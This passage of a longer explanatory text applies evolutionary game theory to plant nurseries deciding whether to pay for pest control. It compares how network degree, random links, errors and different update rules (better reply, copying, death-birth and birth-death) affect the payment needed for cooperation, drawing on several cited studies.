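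When managers make errors, memory lowers the critical payment. At λ = 1 and a payment of 5, a manager without memory copies a neighbour's lapse 73% of the time. With τ = 1, this falls to 6% after a long perfect record. Errors also let a nursery that has stopped cooperating start again, so its neighbours can regain trust in it. Without errors, two adjacent nurseries that have both stopped for a long time would each wait for the other to restart. Kleczkowski and colleagues found that, with errors, the starts of 80% and 20% led to very similar results on the ring after an initial period, so the survival and spread thresholds there are close together.

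### Results with random links

For the runs with random links, Kleczkowski and colleagues set both λ and τ to 1 and started with 80% cooperators. They measured the average share of cooperators after 1,024 rounds in 25 runs, for different payments and numbers of random links. Because they used only the 80% start, the results show the survival threshold but not the payment needed to build cooperation up from 20%.

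Adding links raised the critical payment, as expected from the weakest-link rule. But moving links also reduced cooperation, even though the average degree stayed at 2, so the average degree alone cannot explain the results.

Kleczkowski and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the growing share of nurseries with more links, whose managers see a higher risk of damage. In both kinds of network, the shares of nurseries with at least three and at least four links rose as the number of random links increased.

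### Do the well-connected nurseries cause the loss?

Moving links lowers the average threshold slightly, which seems at first to contradict this explanation. For a manager with 80% trust in each neighbour, the threshold 6 − 10q^k is −2.00 with one neighbour, −0.40 with two, 0.88 with three and 1.90 with four. Each added neighbour raises the threshold by less than the one before, so nurseries that lose a link lower the average by more than nurseries that gain one raise it. The average is −0.40 on the ring and −0.51 after half the links have moved. If the average threshold decided the outcome, moving links would help cooperation slightly.

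The same thing happens with added links. If all 256 nurseries had exactly three neighbours, each would have a threshold of 0.88. With 128 links added at random, they also have three neighbours on average, but their average threshold is only 0.76.

The explanation must therefore lie in the order in which nurseries stop cooperating. With no payment and 80% trust, every nursery on the ring cooperates. After half the links have moved, the 24% with three or more neighbours do not. These nurseries hold 39% of all link ends, so many others see their lapses. A nursery with one link has the lowest threshold, but only while its neighbour cooperates. If that neighbour is a well-connected nursery that has stopped cooperating, the manager has nobody else to rely on and needs a payment of 6. The low thresholds of poorly connected nurseries therefore cannot offset the high thresholds of well-connected ones.

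A condition that Dall'Asta takes from Duncan Watts shows why well-connected agents matter so much. On a large random network, one agent's switch can set off a cascade if the average of

k(k − 1)F/⟨k⟩

over all agents is above 1. Here ⟨k⟩ is the average degree and F is the probability that one switched neighbour is enough to make an agent of degree k switch too. The factor k(k − 1) grows quickly with k because a well-connected agent is more likely to have a neighbour who switches and can pass the switch on to more others.

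Under the weakest-link rule, with no errors and no memory, one lapse is always enough, so F = 1. The average is then 1 for a ring, 1.4 for the degrees produced by moving 128 links and 2.3 for those produced by adding 128. But the condition assumes that links are random apart from the degrees, which makes 1.4 too high for a ring with moved links. Under Barrat and Weigt's convention, such a network has exactly one closed loop in each connected piece, so lapses have few separate routes to spread along.

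More neighbours can also reverse the effect of errors. Suppose that λ = 1, managers have no memory and the payment is 6. A manager who sees a lapse copies it half the time. On the ring, one lapse causes one more on average, too few for lapses to persist. If every nursery also had a third, random neighbour, one lapse would cause an average of 1.5 more, and lapses would persist. The critical payment would then be between 6 and 6.7, above the full cost of control. The threshold would be lower in the simulations with τ = 1, but a result about errors on a ring may not hold on a network with more links.

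These calculations make the explanation plausible, but the simulations do not establish it, because moving links also shortens paths and creates nurseries with only one neighbour. Kleczkowski and colleagues say more work is needed to find out whether path length matters as well.

The two kinds of network could be used to check whether the share of nurseries with three or more neighbours determines the loss of cooperation. Adding about 35 links brings this share to 24%, as does moving 128, so if it does, the two networks should have similar critical payments. The networks would not match exactly, since 3% of nurseries would have four or more links in one and 5% in the other. One could also test this by moving the remaining 128 links, which would raise the share only from 24% to 26%, so most of the loss should already have happened after the first 128.

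A different model of the stag hunt gives some support. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) compares networks whose degrees are equal, moderately unequal and extremely unequal, and reports that more unequal degrees reduce cooperation if agents copy their most successful neighbour. It also reports that the effect depends strongly on how agents revise their actions, and the nursery managers do not revise theirs by copying successful managers.

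Another limitation is that each nursery starts with only two neighbours. A third neighbour raises the threshold of a manager with 80% trust by 1.28, but a ninth raises it by only 0.34. The nurseries also start in a ring, where a lapse can reach a distant nursery only by passing through every nursery in between, so even one random link opens a new route. A few more links might change much less in an industry where each nursery already has ten trading partners.

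### Swapping links to keep every degree fixed

Separating the effect of randomness from that of unequal degrees requires rearranging links without changing any agent's degree. A swap does this by replacing two links, one between u and v and one between x and y, with links between u and y and between x and v, so each of the four agents loses one link and gains one. *Testing Central Structure for Complex Networks* (2026) counts a swap as valid only if it links no agent to itself and creates no duplicate link. Repeating valid swaps makes the network more random. *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (2016) points out that moving single links arbitrarily does not preserve every agent's degree.

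Kleczkowski and colleagues had no such control, and it would have been no use on their ring, because any network in which every agent has exactly two links must consist of one or more rings. On the clock face of twelve nurseries, for example, replacing the links 12–1 and 6–7 with 12–7 and 6–1 gives two separate rings of six. Replacing them with 12–6 and 1–7 gives a single ring with the nurseries in a different order. Since the initial cooperators are placed at random, reordering a single ring does not change the average results.

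A useful control therefore needs more links from the start. If each of the 256 nurseries is linked to its two nearest neighbours on each side, the ring has 512 links. The same simulations could be run on this ring, on a copy with half its links swapped and on a copy with half its links moved. All three networks have an average degree of 4. The ring and the swapped network differ only in where the links go, while the swapped and moved networks differ mainly in how unequal the degrees are.

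If unequal degrees are the whole explanation, swapping links should leave the critical payment unchanged, and moving them should raise it. But swapping may also have an effect, because a lapse can reach many more managers in the same time on a random network than on the ring. Only 12 other nurseries lie within three steps of a given nursery on the ring, compared with up to 52 on a random network with four links per nursery.

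Two comparisons would separate the effect of the average degree from that of the spread of degrees. The first would add 128 links to the original ring by pairing off the nurseries, so that each gains exactly one. This gives the same average degree as adding 128 links at random, but with no spread. The second would increase the spread using the method of *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on heterogeneous Newman-Watts small-world network*, which attaches one end of every added link to an agent from a small chosen group. For the same number of added links, a smaller group makes the degrees more unequal.

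*Social dilemmas, network reciprocity, and small-world property* (Pereira, Ferreira and colleagues, 2024) compares rewired rings with a further control of the same average degree, the random regular network, in which links are random but all agents have the same degree. The games were the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game (where the best reply to a non-cooperating partner is to cooperate), so the results do not carry over to a stag hunt, but the design would.

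In *Randomness enhances cooperation*, Ren, Wang and Qi (2007) compared swapped and moved links in a prisoner's dilemma. They placed 1,000 agents on a ring, each with six links. Half cooperated at the start, and agents could copy neighbours with higher payoffs. Agents earned 1 from each cooperating neighbour if they cooperated and b, which was more than 1, if they defected.

When b was above about 1.04, cooperation was nearly extinct on both the original ring and the fully random network, but it survived when about 20% of links were swapped. Ren and colleagues suggest that the remaining local groups protected cooperators while a few random links helped cooperation spread. When b was lower, every increase in randomness reduced cooperation. Swapping links can therefore raise or lower cooperation without changing any node's degree.

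When links were moved instead of swapped, cooperation rose to a plateau once about 20% of links had moved, and it stayed above the peak reached with swapped links. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to unequal degrees, which helped cooperation in their model but appear to harm it in the nursery model. The two models differ in both the game and the way agents revise their actions, so we cannot tell from this comparison which difference explains the opposite effects. Running the swapped control with the nursery payoffs would at least show whether unequal degrees are harmful there.

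### When the disease itself spreads

In the nursery model, managers respond to the threat of a pest, but no pest ever spreads. Kleczkowski and colleagues think this is probably why the arrangement of links seemed to matter less than the number of neighbours.

A model in which an infection spreads can give the opposite result. Noori, Azimi-Tafreshi and Salahshour (2026), in *The impact of heterogeneity on the co-evolution of cooperation and epidemic spreading*, found that a higher average number of neighbours promotes cooperation. They simulated about 1,000 agents who played a public goods game with their neighbours while an infection passed between them. Each cooperator contributes 1 to a group's pot, which is multiplied by a factor r and divided equally among all members. An infected agent also loses 10. A cooperator has 1% of the usual chance of catching the infection from a neighbour and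 1% of the usual chance of passing it on.

The game by itself gives agents less reason to cooperate as their number of neighbours grows. At r = 1.5, a cooperator with four neighbours gets back 0.30 of each unit it contributes to a group of five, but one with eight neighbours gets back only 0.17 in a group of nine. The infection by itself also spreads more widely on a denser network. But when Noori and colleagues combined the two, denser networks had more cooperation and fewer infections, because more neighbours meant a higher risk of infection and so gave agents more to gain from protecting themselves. They kept r fixed at 1.5, so the result does not depend on adjusting r for group size.

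Well-connected agents are the first to cooperate in the infection model, because they face the highest risk and cooperating removes almost all of it, even if their neighbours do not cooperate. In the nursery model they are the first to give up, because a nursery gains nothing from control if one neighbour does nothing.

The nursery figures can illustrate this if control protects a nursery's own stock. Suppose that no neighbour cooperates and each has a 10% chance of passing on the pest, or 0.1% if the manager pays for control. A nursery that does nothing now has healthy stock if it escapes the pest, and affected stock still costs it 10. With two neighbours, control saves an average of 1.88, so the manager needs a payment of 4.12. The payment needed falls to 2.60 with four neighbours and 0.38 with eight. Under the weakest-link rule, the same manager would need 6 with any number of neighbours.

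The result depends on who faces the risk as well as how many neighbours they have. When Noori and colleagues put the game on one network and the infection on another, cooperation fell, because the agents with the most influence in the game were no longer those most exposed to infection. Plant nurseries could face a similar problem if managers watch the nurseries next door while the pest arrives through long-distance trade.

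Cooperation also fell when the cost of infection varied among agents from 0 to 10 instead of being 5 for everyone. Agents with low costs had little reason to protect themselves and kept the infection going. Noori and colleagues call this a weakest-link problem, but they do not use the weakest-link payoff rule. In their model, one careless neighbour raises an agent's risk without cancelling the benefit of protection.

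They also ran the model on two networks of real contacts and found the same general pattern. One had 134 students at a French high school, with an average degree of about 6, and the other had 410 people at a Dublin science gallery, with an average degree of about 13. Comparing the two gives only weak evidence about degree, since the networks also differ in size and kind of contact.

For an actual pest, the effect of having more trading partners depends on which losses control can prevent. Extra partners give a nursery manager more reason to pay for control if most of the damage comes from infection of the nursery's own plants and control protects them well. They give the manager less reason if most of the damage comes from movement bans after an outbreak at another nursery. Bate, Jones and Kleczkowski (2021), in *Modelling the effectiveness of collaborative schemes for disease and pest outbreak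 prevention*, model a voluntary biosecurity scheme with both kinds of loss and find that it needs government support.

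## Choosing the rule by which agents change their actions

A nursery manager might work out which action pays more given what the neighbours are doing, or might copy one of the neighbours who are earning more. The number of neighbours has a different effect under each rule, even with the same payoffs and the same network. If managers work out the better reply, the long-run selection threshold is a payment of 1 however many neighbours they have. If they copy, the threshold can be −1.5 with two neighbours, −0.25 with four and 0.38 with eight.

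These figures are payments per link, for nurseries that play the two-player game with each neighbour and add up the payoffs.

### Better replies with errors

In log-linear learning, agents revise their actions one at a time, in random order. A revising agent looks at its neighbours' current actions and cooperates with probability

1/(1 + e^(−λG)),

where G is its gain from cooperating instead of doing nothing. Managers in the pest-control model made errors according to the same formula, and λ again measures their accuracy. Here, though, agents have no memory and never move simultaneously. If m of a nursery's k neighbours cooperate, then

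G = 10m − (6 − p)k.

Wang and colleagues use a potential function to find where this process leads. The function gives each state of the whole network a number, which changes by exactly G when an agent starts to cooperate. For the nurseries, it is

Φ = (4 + p) × (links between two cooperators) + (6 − p) × (links between two non-cooperators).

Links between a cooperator and a non-cooperator add nothing to Φ. When a nursery with m cooperating neighbours starts to cooperate, the network gains m links between cooperators and loses k − m links between non-cooperators. Φ therefore changes by (4 + p)m − (6 − p)(k − m), which equals G.

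In the long run, the probability of each state is proportional to e^(λΦ), which physicists call a Gibbs distribution. For two linked nurseries with a payment of 2 and λ = 0.5, the state in which both cooperate has a weight of e³, or 20.1, the state in which neither does has a weight of e², or 7.4, and each of the two mixed states has a weight of 1. Both nurseries therefore cooperate 68% of the time, neither does 25% of the time, and only one does 7% of the time.

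On any connected network, Φ is highest when all agents do the same thing. With L links, Φ equals (4 + p)L when everyone cooperates and (6 − p)L when nobody does. These are equal at p = 1 for any degree, but degree affects how strongly the long run favours one side. In a network of N agents with k neighbours each, the odds of full cooperation against none are e^(λ(p − 1)Nk) to 1. For 256 nurseries with λ = 0.1 and a payment of p = 1.1, the odds are about 170 to 1 with two neighbours and 28,000 to 1 with four. At a payment of 0.9, the same odds favour no cooperation.

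The next table compares four nurseries in a ring, where each has two neighbours, with four nurseries that are all linked to one another. It gives the share of time the nurseries spend in each state when λ = 0.2.

| Payment | All cooperate, k = 2 | All cooperate, k = 3 | None cooperates, k = 2 | None cooperates, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 7% | 50% | 79% |
| 1 | 27% | 40% | 27% | 40% |
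| 2 | 50% | 79% | 10% | 7% |

Wang and colleagues prove the general result for regular networks, in which all agents have the same degree: the long-run chance that everyone takes the risk-dominant action rises with that degree. They also prove that this chance rises when any single link is added to a connected network. The potential function Φ shows why. When the payment p is above 1, a new link adds 4 + p to Φ if everyone cooperates, and no more than that in any other state. Full cooperation therefore becomes more likely relative to every state in which the two linked agents do not both cooperate. When p is below 1, the same argument applies to everyone doing nothing. In their numerical examples, Wang and colleagues use a task difficulty of 0.3, which corresponds to a payment of 3 in the nursery game, so more links always help cooperation there.

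### How accurate the agents must be

Wang and colleagues also derive a minimum for the chance of full coordination. In nursery terms, at a payment above 1, all N nurseries cooperate with a probability of at least

(1/(1 + e^(−λk(p − 1))))^N.

The accuracy λ and the number of neighbours k matter only through their product λk, so doubling the number of neighbours halves the accuracy that guarantees a given chance of full cooperation. Suppose a government pays 2 per link and wants all 256 nurseries to cooperate 90% of the time. An accuracy of 3.9 is enough with two neighbours, 1.9 with four and 1.0 with eight.

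Wang and colleagues conclude that the accuracy needed is inversely proportional to degree. Their proof establishes this for the accuracy required by their guarantee, which is roughly six times what agents actually need. Computing the long-run distribution directly gives a needed accuracy of about 0.67 on a ring where each agent has two neighbours and 0.33 where each has four, so doubling the number of neighbours still roughly halves the accuracy needed.

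The long-run selection threshold stays at 1, but the payment needed for reliable cooperation depends on the number of neighbours. With λ = 0.5, the government would have to pay about 3.9 per link for 256 nurseries on a ring to cooperate fully 90% of the time. If each nursery had four neighbours, a payment just over 1 would be enough. More links make single errors rarer, because a nursery with more cooperating neighbours has more to lose by stopping. But a densely linked network that starts without cooperation may stay that way for a very long time, as in a well-mixed population.

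The same reasoning explains why unequal degrees reduce coordination. At a payment of 2 and λ = 0.5, a nursery whose neighbours all cooperate fails to cooperate 4.7% of the time if it has one neighbour, 0.25% if it has two and 0.01% if it has three. Making degrees unequal by moving a link end from one nursery to another therefore adds more errors than it prevents. In the pest-control model, by contrast, the well-connected nurseries probably caused the loss of coordination.

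For low accuracy, Wang and colleagues prove that a regular network gives the highest chance of full coordination for a given number of links. They also estimate how much unequal degrees reduce this chance. For the nursery, its logarithm falls by about λ²(p − 1)²N/8 times the variance of the degrees. Moving half the links on the ring of 256 gives a variance of 0.75. At λ = 0.1 and a payment of 2, this makes full cooperation about 21% less likely than on the ring, although it almost never happens on either network at such low accuracy. The estimate assumes that Φ follows a bell curve, which is a reliable approximation only when accuracy is low. Wang and colleagues leave open whether regular networks are best at every accuracy, although a regular network did best in their comparison with random networks of 14 agents and 42 links.

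### Averaged payoffs and the weakest-link rule

If a nursery averages its payoffs over its neighbours instead of adding them up, G is divided by k. On a regular network, this is equivalent to dividing λ by k. The product λk in the guarantee becomes λ, so extra neighbours no longer reduce the accuracy needed to guarantee coordination. The long-run selection threshold stays at 1. With averaged payoffs, λ = 0.4 and a payment of 2, four nurseries all cooperate 50% of the time in a ring and 52% of the time when fully linked. With the summed payoffs in the table, moving from a ring to full linking raised the share from 50% to 79%. On a network with unequal degrees, averaging in effect gives each agent its own accuracy, λ/k, and the formula e^(λΦ) no longer holds in general.

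One should therefore check whether the stakes grow with the number of links. A robot that helps more partners may gain more in total from getting its action right. A nursery with a fixed amount of stock probably does not, in which case most of the benefit that Wang and colleagues find from having more links disappears.

The weakest-link rule generally has no potential function, because the value of one neighbour's cooperation depends on what the other neighbours do. When errors are rare, one can instead compare the errors needed to leave each equilibrium. On a ring of 256 nurseries at a payment below 6, one error is enough to end all cooperation, and the nursery that makes it loses 4 + p. Restoring cooperation takes at least 128 errors, each with a loss of 6 − p. The total losses are equal at a payment of about 5.9. The threshold of 1 therefore depends on both the share rule and how agents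 revise their actions.

Log-linear learning is a reasonable model of agents who know their own payoffs, can see what their neighbours are doing and make fewer errors when more is at stake. It suits engineered agents, whose designers can program the rule directly. It also suits nursery managers who know what pest control costs and what healthy stock is worth. Managers who have never tried pest control and cannot estimate its benefit may instead copy a prosperous neighbour.

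### Copying successful neighbours

*A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) studies copying in a prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator gives each neighbour a benefit b, at a cost c per neighbour. Under the paper's main rule, death-birth updating, a randomly chosen agent dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place, each with a chance proportional to its fitness, 1 − w + w × payoff. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) describes the same process as social learning, in which a random agent decides to change its strategy and picks a neighbour to copy, favouring successful ones.

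The derivation assumes weak selection, so w is very small and payoffs only slightly affect who copies whom. It also assumes that the population is much larger than k, that every agent has k neighbours and that the network has no short loops.

Suppose that a cooperator and a defector are both neighbours of the agent who is revising. Let q(C|C) be the probability that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates, and q(C|D) the same probability for a defector's neighbour. Leaving out what the revising agent gives them, which is the same for both, their expected payoffs are

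cooperator: b(k − 1)q(C|C) − ck

defector: b(k − 1)q(C|D).

To compare them, one needs the difference between the two probabilities. Ohtsuki and colleagues estimate it with a pair approximation, which tracks how often each combination of actions occurs on a link and infers larger patterns from those frequencies. Agents resemble their neighbours because they copy them. Under weak selection, this local resemblance settles down long before the overall share of cooperators changes much, and it does so when

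(k − 1)(q(C|C) − q(C|D)) = 1.

In other words, a cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its other k − 1 neighbours than a defector has. The cooperator's advantage is therefore b − ck, and selection favours cooperation if

b/c > k.

The extra cooperating neighbour brings in b once, but the cooperator pays c for all k neighbours, so each additional link makes cooperation harder.

In the nursery version of the prisoner's dilemma, a nursery has healthy stock whenever its neighbour cooperates, and b = 10 and c = 6 − p, where p is the payment. Selection then favours cooperation when the payment exceeds 6 − 10/k, where k is the number of neighbours. This threshold is 1 with two neighbours, 3.5 with four and 4.75 with eight. Managers who work out the better reply would need a payment of 6 in every case.

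Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the rule in simulations with 100 and 500 agents on rings, lattices, random networks and scale-free networks, in which a few agents have very many links. Average degrees ranged from 2 to 10, and each estimate came from a million runs. Cooperation needed a ratio of at least k in all cases, and sometimes slightly more. The excess over k was largest on networks with unequal degrees and an average of ten neighbours, and smaller with 500 agents than with 100. The rule has since prompted experiments with people on fixed networks.

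In these results, selection "favours" cooperation if a single cooperator is more likely to take over the population than it would be if payoffs had no effect. Among 100 agents, that baseline chance is 1%. For b = 5, c = 1, k = 4 and w = 0.01, the formula of Ohtsuki and colleagues gives about 1.5%, so most attempts to introduce cooperation would still fail.

### The rule for a stag hunt

The same method works for any game with two actions. Suppose that a cooperator earns A beside a cooperator and B beside a defector, and that a defector earns C beside a cooperator and D beside a defector. Over the long run, with rare random changes of action, selection favours cooperation if

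σA + B > C + σD.

Nowak and colleagues call σ the structure coefficient. In a large well-mixed population it is 1, and the condition is the one for risk dominance. For death-birth updating on a large regular network,

σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1).

A value above 1 gives more weight to what happens when two neighbours act alike. A payoff-dominant equilibrium can then win even if it is not risk-dominant.

For the nursery stag hunt, A = 10 + p, B = p and C = D = 6. The condition becomes σ(4 + p) > 6 − p, which simplifies to

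p > 1 − 5/k.

No incentive is needed with up to five neighbours, since the threshold is exactly zero at k = 5. The threshold rises to 0.5 at k = 10 and approaches the well-mixed value of 1 as k grows.

The ring shows how copying helps cooperation. Suppose a block of cooperators borders a block of nurseries that do nothing. The cooperator at the edge earns 10 + 2p over its two links, the cooperator behind it earns 20 + 2p, and every non-cooperator earns 12. If the non-cooperator at the edge revises, it copies either a cooperator earning 10 + 2p or a non-cooperator earning 12. If the cooperator at the edge revises, it copies either a cooperator earning 20 + 2p or a non-cooperator earning 12. With no payment, the cooperator earns 2 less than the non-cooperator in the first case and 8 more in the second. Under weak selection, only the sum of the two differences matters. That sum is 6 + 4p, which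 is positive at any payment above −1.5, in agreement with the formula for k = 2.

Under the better-reply rule, a cooperator at the same edge with one cooperating neighbour and no payment should stop cooperating, because it needs 60% of its neighbours to cooperate and only half do. A manager who copies will tend to continue, because the cooperating neighbour is earning 20 and the other only 12. Records of what managers do in this position could help show which rule they follow.

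A payment above 1 − 5/k does not mean that cooperation will spread easily from one nursery. For a single cooperator to have a better than 1/N chance of taking over, the formulas of Ohtsuki and colleagues require

p > 6 − 10(k + 1)²/(3k²).

This is also −1.5 with two neighbours, but 0.79 with four and 1.78 with eight, and it approaches 2.67 as k grows. With four neighbours and no payment, a lone cooperator does worse than chance, but a lone non-cooperator among cooperators does even worse, so the long run still favours cooperation.

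The long-run advantage can also be small. With 256 nurseries, four neighbours each, no payment and w = 0.001, the population would cooperate about 56% of the time. But under the better-reply rule, populations with accurate agents spend almost all their time in the favoured state.

### Why the order of copying matters

Ohtsuki and colleagues compared death-birth updating with two alternatives. In one, imitation updating, the revising agent includes its own action among those it may copy, again in proportion to fitness. The rule for the prisoner's dilemma becomes b/c > k + 2, and the threshold in the nursery stag hunt becomes 1 − 5/(k + 2).

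In birth-death updating, an agent reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. At the edge of a group, a cooperator competes directly with the defector next to it. Among their other k − 1 neighbours, the cooperator still has one more cooperator than the defector does, but the defector also has this cooperator as a neighbour. Both therefore have the same number of cooperating neighbours, and in a prisoner's dilemma the defector gets the higher payoff because it doesn't bear the cost of cooperating.

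In the nursery stag hunt on a ring, where cooperators and defectors meet, the cooperating nursery earns 10 + 2p and the defecting one earns 12, so cooperation needs a payment p above 1. Under birth-death updating, the structure coefficient is 1 on every large regular network, so the threshold is 1 however many neighbours each agent has.

| Long-run selection threshold | Stag hunt, k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Prisoner's dilemma, k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
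|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better reply with errors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Birth-death copying | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Imitation | −0.25 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 3.50 | 4.33 | 5.00 |
| Death-birth copying | −1.50 | −0.25 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 3.50 | 4.75 |

Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, show that under weak selection on a regular network, birth-death updating never favours cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, regardless of how many cooperators there are at the start or how they are arranged. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, find it troubling that the order of birth and death determines whether cooperation is favoured, since real populations do not strictly alternate between the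 two. They propose a mixture of birth-death and death-birth updating.

Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, show that whether a rule favours cooperation depends on which step payoffs affect, as well as on the order of birth and death. In one of their rules, a random agent reproduces and its offspring then replaces a neighbour, more often one with a low payoff. Although birth comes before death, the condition for cooperation is the same as under death-birth updating. In both cases, payoffs affect the second step, when the neighbours of one agent compete. If payoffs affect only the first step, the network does not help cooperation.

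Death-birth updating is a reasonable model when agents periodically reconsider their actions, can see how well their neighbours are doing and give little weight to their own results. A new owner of a nursery might behave like this. Imitation updating is more plausible for an established manager, who can compare the neighbours' results with the nursery's own. Birth-death updating fits cases where successful agents spread their actions to neighbours, as when a profitable nursery buys a neighbouring one and runs it the same way. None of these rules fits well if agents cannot see each other's earnings.

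On a regular network, the copying thresholds are the same whether payoffs are added or averaged, because averaging divides every payoff by k. This only weakens selection, which the derivation already assumes to be weak.

### Networks with unequal degrees

The average degree can be misleading when agents differ in their number of neighbours. In a star, one central agent is linked to all the others, which have no other links. The average degree is just under 2, so the formula for regular networks would give the nurseries a threshold of about −1.5. Nowak and colleagues report that σ is exactly 1 for death-birth updating on a star of any size, which makes the threshold 1.

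Konno (2010), in *A Condition for Cooperation in a Game on Complex Networks*, argues that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma depends on the average degree of an agent's neighbours. If neighbours' degrees are unrelated, this is ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, the average squared degree divided by the average degree. On the ring of 256 nurseries, moving 128 links raises it from 2 to about 2.4, and adding 128 raises it to about 3.3. The threshold for the prisoner's dilemma version of the nursery game would then rise from 1 on the ring to 1.8 with moved links and 3 with added links. These figures are rough because Konno's method assumes a random network, and a partly rewired ring keeps much of its local structure. Konno concludes that regular networks favour cooperation most and large scale-free networks least.

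Allen and colleagues instead allow links to differ in strength, but require every agent to spend the same total time with its neighbours. If an agent spends shares w₁, w₂ and so on of its time with different neighbours, its effective number of neighbours is 1/(w₁² + w₂² + …). Suppose each nursery does half its trade with one partner and splits the rest equally among five others. It then has six partners but an effective number of only 3.3. Under death-birth updating, this lowers the threshold in the stag hunt from 0.17, the value for six equal partners, to −0.5.

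When agents have different effective numbers of neighbours, the network's effective degree is a weighted harmonic mean of those numbers, so it depends heavily on the smallest ones. Allen and colleagues describe two equally large groups, one a ring and the other fully linked, with very weak links between them. As the groups grow, the average degree increases without limit, but the effective degree approaches 4. A survey that only counts trading partners could therefore overstate the payment needed.

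### Random links in simulated dilemmas

On a large regular network, the formula b/c > k does not depend on whether the links are local or random. This is partly because its derivation uses the pair approximation, which ignores short loops, and assumes weak selection, which makes copying nearly random. Simulations with stronger selection give more complicated results.

With strong selection, groups can freeze. If every nursery on the original ring copied the most successful nursery among itself and its neighbours, any block of three or more cooperators would keep its size for all payments between −4 and 1. In *Social games in a social network*, Abramson and Kuperman used this kind of copying in a prisoner's dilemma with 1,000 agents. To prevent freezing, they switched the action of one random agent after each round. Two cooperators earned 1 each, a defector earned 1.2 from a cooperator, and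 all other payoffs were zero.

When agents had an average of four neighbours and about 10% of the links had moved, nearly 40% of agents defected, compared with about 20% on more regular or more random networks. Abramson and Kuperman suggest that cooperators survive in small compact groups on the ring. A few random links expose these groups to more defectors, while many random links let distant cooperators reconnect.

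The effect of random links depended on the number of neighbours. With six neighbours, a few random links slightly reduced defection. With eight, defection again had a small peak, and with ten or more, the share of defectors changed steadily in one direction as more links became random. Abramson and Kuperman could not explain the result for six neighbours, which at other payoffs resembled the result for four. Each result is an average of only ten runs, so the small dip at six neighbours and the small peak at eight are weaker evidence than the large peak at four.

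When Ren and colleagues swapped links, some randomness helped cooperation at high temptations. Their agents picked a random neighbour and copied it with a probability that rose with its advantage in payoff. Random links helped over a narrower range of temptations when copying was noisier. Together with Abramson and Kuperman's results, this means that whether a small share of random links helps or harms cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma depends on degree, temptation and how noisy the copying is.

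Pereira and colleagues used a similar copying rule, with up to a million agents, to compare 4 and 16 neighbours on a ring, a ring with 10% of links moved and a fully rewired network. More neighbours did not help cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. On the networks with moved links, full cooperation broke down at a lower temptation with 16 neighbours than with 4, although cooperators and defectors then coexisted over a wider range. Moving 10% of the links helped cooperation when the temptation was close to 1. In the snowdrift game, results with 16 neighbours on the fully rewired network were close to those for a well-mixed population.

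Extra neighbours reduce cooperation, which is consistent with the b/c > k rule, but they also change how strongly agents respond to payoffs. Agents add up their payoffs over all their links, so payoff differences between agents tend to be larger with 16 neighbours than with 4, and copying is less random. Repeating the runs with payoffs averaged over links would separate this effect from that of the number of neighbours.

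### Public goods games on any network

In a public goods game, agents interact in groups instead of pairs. Each agent hosts a group of itself and its neighbours, and a cooperator contributes 1 to the pot of every group it belongs to. The pot is multiplied by r, the synergy factor, and shared equally within the group. The lowest r at which selection favours cooperation corresponds to the smallest benefit-to-cost ratio at which it does so in the donation game.

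Wang and Su (2024), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, derive this critical factor for any unweighted network under weak selection. They trace each agent's action back to the neighbour it was copied from, then to the agent that neighbour copied, and so on, until the histories of any two agents meet in a common source. The shorter the expected time to that meeting, the more likely the two agents are to act alike. Wang and Su find these times by solving a set of linear equations, then use them to calculate how much of the benefit of cooperation goes to other cooperators.

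The star never supports cooperation in the pairwise donation game, but it does so fairly easily here. Under death-birth updating, an outer agent that revises can only copy the centre, so the outcome depends on which outer agent the centre copies when it revises. Each outer agent belongs to its own group of two and to the centre's group, so a cooperator contributes 2 in total. Because all outer agents share the centre's pot equally, a cooperator's only advantage over a defector is the r/2 it gets back from its own group. Cooperation therefore needs r/2 > 2, or r > 4, whatever the size of the star. A square lattice with eight neighbours per agent needs r above about 5.8.

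One long-range link can greatly change the critical factor. According to Wang and Su's formulas, linking the centres of two large stars lowers it from 4 to about 1.8 under death-birth updating. If agents instead compare their payoff with that of one random neighbour, the critical factor falls to about 2.7. The link hardly changes the average degree.

On random networks of 100 agents, the critical factor rose with the average degree, as in pairwise games. It also rose as links in a ring, where each agent had four neighbours, were rewired at random. Wang and Su attribute this to the loss of triangles of mutually linked agents, which noticeably help cooperation under death-birth updating but not under pairwise comparison. Cooperation benefited slightly when degrees were moderately unequal but suffered when they were very unequal.

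Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, give simpler, approximate thresholds for cooperation on networks with links of different strengths. They find that weakening the links between well-connected agents and strengthening those between poorly connected ones lowers the threshold in both pairwise and public goods games. When each link's strength was inversely proportional to the product of the two agents' degrees, networks with unequal degrees could support cooperation better than regular ones. They tested this approach on 30,000 random networks and 13 real ones, all under death-birth updating.

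Agents may also copy actions that are common around them. In *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*, Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 agents who weighed a neighbour's payoff against how common its action was nearby. Agents had four neighbours on average in every network. Conformity helped cooperation on a ring, made almost no difference after 5% of links had been moved, and hindered cooperation on a scale-free network. Well-connected cooperators in the scale-free network would otherwise have spread cooperation through their high payoffs, but they tended to follow their less-connected neighbours.

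## Finding out whether cooperation can spread from a few agents

Long-run selection describes where a population spends its time after many errors or random changes. A government that has persuaded a few nurseries to pay for pest control more immediately needs to know whether their neighbours will join, and then the neighbours' neighbours. This depends on the spread threshold. The calculations below use the share rule, under which a nursery cooperates if at least a share (6 − p)/10 of its neighbours do. Managers choose the better reply to what their neighbours are doing and at first make no errors.

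### Spread along a ring

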